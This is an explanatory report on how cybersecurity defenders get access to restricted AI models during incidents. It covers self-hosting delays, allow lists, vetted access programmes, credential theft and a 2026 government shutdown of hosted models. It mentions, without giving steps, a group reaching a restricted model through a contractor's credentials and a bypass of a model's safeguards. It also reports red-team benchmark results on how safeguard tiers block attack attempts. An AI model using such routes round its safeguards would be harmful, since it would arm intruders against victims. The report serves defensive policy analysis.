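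Self-hosted models also need upkeep. The software that runs them needs security patches, and somebody must decide when to replace the model and test the replacement. The next model may not be available to download. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company says it will release GLM-5.4's parameters once it has finished strengthening the model's safety, but has not given a date. An organisation can keep running the model it has, but may fall further behind hosted models than the six or seven months Barry measured.

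### Starting after the breach

A company that first thinks of self-hosting when a hosted model blocks its logs will face a delay of its own:

delay = time to get hardware + download + installation and testing + connection to the evidence

The time needed to get hardware varies most. Buying GPUs can take months, which is too long for the current incident. Renting a server could take minutes if the company already has an account and the supplier has a server available, or days if the company needs a contract and approval from its finance department. Downloading the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes about 1.8 hours at one gigabit per second. A company that has disconnected itself from the internet to contain the attack would need another way to get the file.

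How long installation takes depends on who does it. Cisco Talos points out that Hugging Face could switch models at short notice because hosting open-weight models is its business. An engineer who has installed one before might need an afternoon, while someone learning during a breach could take days and might make a mistake that exposes the evidence or causes the model to miss part of the log. The team then has to connect the model to its records and check the first results by hand, because the team doesn't yet know what errors the model tends to make.

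A victim with rented hardware and an experienced engineer could still set up a model during an attack in less time than a two-day review for vetted access, but most victims would have neither. They could apply for access and begin setting up a model at the same time, if they had enough people to do both while containing the attack.

Preparation removes most of this delay and costs much less than a permanent server. A team can store a tested copy of the model, write down the exact installation steps, open an account with a server rental company and practise once or twice a year on an old incident. During an incident, it would then depend mainly on finding an available server. A smaller model on a machine the team already owns, such as GLM-5.3-Flash on the Mac, would let the team start reading logs while it looked for one.

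## Static allow lists and the ways they fail

A self-hosted model works without a provider's permission. With a static allow list, the provider still decides who gets access, but it decides before the incident, so responders already on the list can start at once. The weakness is that somebody has to predict who will need help and with what, and intruders often pick victims nobody thought to list.

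### What the software checks

Some allow lists name accounts or organisations, and others name tools or kinds of work.

| List of | Check at the moment of a request | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts or organisations | Look up the account behind the login or key | Accepts anyone who holds the credential |
| Tools | Compare the tool's name with the list | Accepts harmful use of an approved tool |
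| Kinds of work | A classifier decides which kind the request belongs to | Puts the request in the wrong category |

Every request to a hosted model carries a credential, such as an API key or a login token. The provider's software uses it to find the account, reads the account's permission and applies the matching safeguards. This usually takes a few milliseconds, far less than the model needs to write its answer. Checking whether an AI agent may use a tool is just as quick. If a company lets its agent use a log-search program but not a remote command line, the software only has to compare the requested tool's name with the names on the list.

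A static allow list can permit kinds of work, but requests don't come labelled by kind. Anthropic lets all customers use its general models for code review, patching known issues, finding flaws in their own source code and sorting security alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The decision to allow alert sorting is made in advance, but a classifier still has to decide whether each request is alert sorting. This adds little time, but the classifier can be wrong.

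Providers often combine the two kinds of list. Anthropic loosens safeguards for the accounts of Red Team Access members, but classifiers still block members in real time if they try to deploy ransomware.

### How a vetted programme becomes a list

Once a trusted-access programme has admitted a member, it is as fast as a simple list because it uses the same quick lookup. When Anthropic approved one firm in September, it wrote that it had "adjusted the safeguards applied to your account(s)" and named the accounts. From then on, the firm's requests depended on that setting, and nobody reviewed its application again before the model answered. A vetted programme differs from a simple list in how the provider adds, rechecks, monitors and removes members.

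Project Glasswing began as something close to a simple list. Anthropic chose roughly 50 partners for the launch in April and announced about 150 more on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access.

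In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. It moved Glasswing partners into the top tier, Specialized Access, without asking them to reapply for the models they already used. New applicants to that tier still face an in-depth review, so two organisations with the same permissions may have passed different checks, months apart. Carrying the old partners over spared them an interruption, but Anthropic still relies partly on choices it made in spring. Its main rules set no regular schedule for rechecking members.

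### Who gets left out

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, so it reached at most one in a thousand of those.

Location mattered as well as size. Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and the Indian software industry body Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic arguing that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide (The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026)). The June expansion included some Indian organisations, which Anthropic did not name. In November, Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur that says it has more than 3,500 employees, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2 through the merged programme.

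Most of the known partners were very large. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) names Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that such help should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies" (Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was opening its own programme to vetted federal, state and local government offices at the time.

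Choosing the largest organisations for an allow list makes sense when the aim is to find flaws in software, but the same list can be a poor one for helping victims of attacks. If Apple repairs a bug, everyone who uses the product benefits, whereas analysing a hospital's logs during an incident mainly helps that hospital.

Anthropic has found one way to reach defenders who are not on its allow list. In August it made Mythos 5, a restricted model, available in Claude Security, its product for scanning code and suggesting patches (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Customers can use the product to find flaws in their code, but not to determine what an intruder has taken.

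### One attack and a list of response teams

An allow list might work better during incidents if it named national response teams and accredited response firms, which can help other organisations. Suppose intruders use a flaw in a popular file-transfer program to break into 200 organisations in one country over a weekend. An AI company's list includes the national response team and 12 accredited firms, all already cleared to work on other organisations' systems. The national team can handle ten victims at a time, each firm can handle five, and a first investigation takes five days. These numbers are all assumptions.

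| Victim | Likely route to a listed responder | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | National team, which puts critical infrastructure first | Hours |
| Bank | Accredited firm, under a contract agreed in advance | Hours |
| Regional hospital with no such contract | National team, if it has room, or an accredited firm | Up to five days |
| Manufacturer with 40 employees | Accredited firm, after its existing clients | Five to ten days |
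| Volunteer who maintains free software | National team, if it accepts the case | Ten days, or no help at all |

Seventy victims get help immediately, another 70 after five days and the last 60 after ten. The listed responders have instant access to the model, so the delay comes entirely from there being too few of them. The manufacturer might do better to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access itself, which has a two-day target, if anybody there knows how to use the model on the company's logs.

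National teams also need the AI company's agreement to be listed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to be offered a place in Glasswing, about two months after the launch (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). In the United States, the rollout did not go smoothly even for an important cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

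Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass on its models' capabilities. That could affect some national teams, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

### When the wrong person holds an approved account

A list of accounts provides no way to distinguish an employee from an intruder who has taken over the employee's account. Ondrejka, whose company sells AI planning software to military commands and would benefit from wider access, concedes this point in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026).

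The most damaging account for an intruder to take over may be one at a listed incident-response firm, because its staff submit other companies' logs and malware every day and the intruder's requests would look much like theirs. An intruder using a bank's account would be easier to spot, because a sudden series of questions about attacking another organisation's network would stand out to anyone monitoring the account.

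A less noticeable failure is that former employees can keep their access. If the list names an organisation, a person who leaves should lose access when the employer closes their login, but a key they copied keeps working until it expires. If the list names an individual, the approval may outlast the job that justified it.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, since the day the company announced it earlier that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, backed by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It then guessed the model's location, helped by information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up (Quiroz-Gutierrez,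 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and said it had no indication that the activity had spread further. On this account, the gap was at a contractor whose staff needed access for other reasons and were not on the public list of partners, so it did not require a mistake by any of the chosen partners.

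David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. As a rough calculation, if 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. Adding defenders to a list helps more victims but also raises this risk.

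### Work that nobody foresaw

Lists of approved work go out of date when attackers change their methods. In July, Hugging Face's responders had to decode messages that AI agents had disguised. A list written a year earlier would probably not have mentioned that task. A classifier could reasonably have put the task under either malware analysis, which a provider might allow, or command and control, which it might block.

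The provider has to decide in advance what happens to work that fits no category. Blocking it makes responders wait until somebody revises the list, but allowing it creates a gap that attackers can use too. Broad categories such as "incident response" cope better with new attacks than narrow tasks do, but they leave more decisions to the classifier.

Lists of approved tools have a similar weakness. An investigation may need an unlisted decoder for an unusual file format, which an administrator then has to approve before the AI agent can run it. An approved tool may also be open to misuse. Responders can use PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, to collect evidence from hundreds of machines, but an intruder can use it to take control of them.

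### The June 2026 shutdown

A list can also fail when a new rule requires information it doesn't contain. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

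Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It knew which organisations it had approved for Mythos 5, but a partner's staff may hold many nationalities. It therefore disabled both models worldwide, while its other models stayed available. According to Nextgov, those affected included the National Security Agency, which was using the latest version of Mythos.

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Their foreign employees could use it too, so listed companies didn't have to split their security teams by nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and everyone else remained barred (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on both models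 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days, and even the listed organisations had been without Mythos 5 for at least 14 days.

The interim list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Many were Fortune 500 companies, and the administration did not publicly explain how it chose them (Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). Also on 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to selected partners approved by the government. For a few days, the US government helped decide which defenders could use both companies' newest models.

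Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The immediate harm to incident response is harder to establish, because Fable 5 was already blocking much security work, Opus 4.8 remained available, and partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days. Axios mentions no intrusion that the shutdown made worse.

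Anthropic attributes the order to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, adds that unauthorised access to restricted models reportedly also influenced the White House. If the commentary is right, leaks like those in April contributed to every approved defender losing access in June.

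Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a hosted model as an export, although the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the government can use this power again, it could cut foreign responders off from any American hosted model during an incident. An approved organisation therefore needs a fallback that the same order would not remove, such as an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

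### Repairing a list, and the cost in speed

A thief who steals a credential at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is three and a half days for a seven-day credential and half an hour for a one-hour one. Software can renew short-lived credentials automatically in seconds, so they add almost no delay on a normal day. During an intrusion, however, the team may have shut down the login system that issues them, which would lock its own responders out of the model. A separate emergency login system avoids this. Short lifetimes also give little protection against an intruder who controls a machine that can renew the credential by itself.

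Periodic rechecks remove people who have left and organisations that no longer qualify. If members confirm their users once a month, someone who has left but was overlooked stays on the list for about 15 days on average, compared with six months under a yearly check. A recheck that suspends access until it is complete could delay a responder as long as a new application, which takes at least two days for Defense Access. The provider could avoid that by leaving the old permission in place during the review and giving extra time to members who report an incident.

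Limiting which tasks an account can perform reduces what someone who steals it can do. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten exercises in which a model must plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. It ran each exercise five times with each set of safeguards, and Help Net Security reported the results.

| Type of account | Attempts blocked, out of 50 | Attempts that succeeded |
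|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

A thief with a Defense Access account would therefore get much less help with an attack than one with a Red Team account, though still some. This supports Anthropic's advice to give the higher tiers only to staff who need them. But a responder with Defense Access who needs to reproduce an intruder's exploit has to pass the task to a colleague with Red Team Access, if there is one, or wait for a review that currently takes more than two weeks. The exercises were attacks, so they did not measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate investigation.

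Monitoring can catch a stolen account that passes every other check, but legitimate activity in an emergency also looks suspicious. A responder may log in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar place and upload thousands of malicious files. Suspending the account automatically would stop a thief within seconds, but could cut off a defender during an incident. The provider could instead call a contact registered beforehand, which would take minutes if somebody answered and would leave a thief active in the meantime.

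None of these measures helps a victim who was never on the list. To help such a victim, the provider has to add members during the incident, through emergency access or a very fast review, and do the checks it had meant to finish in advance.
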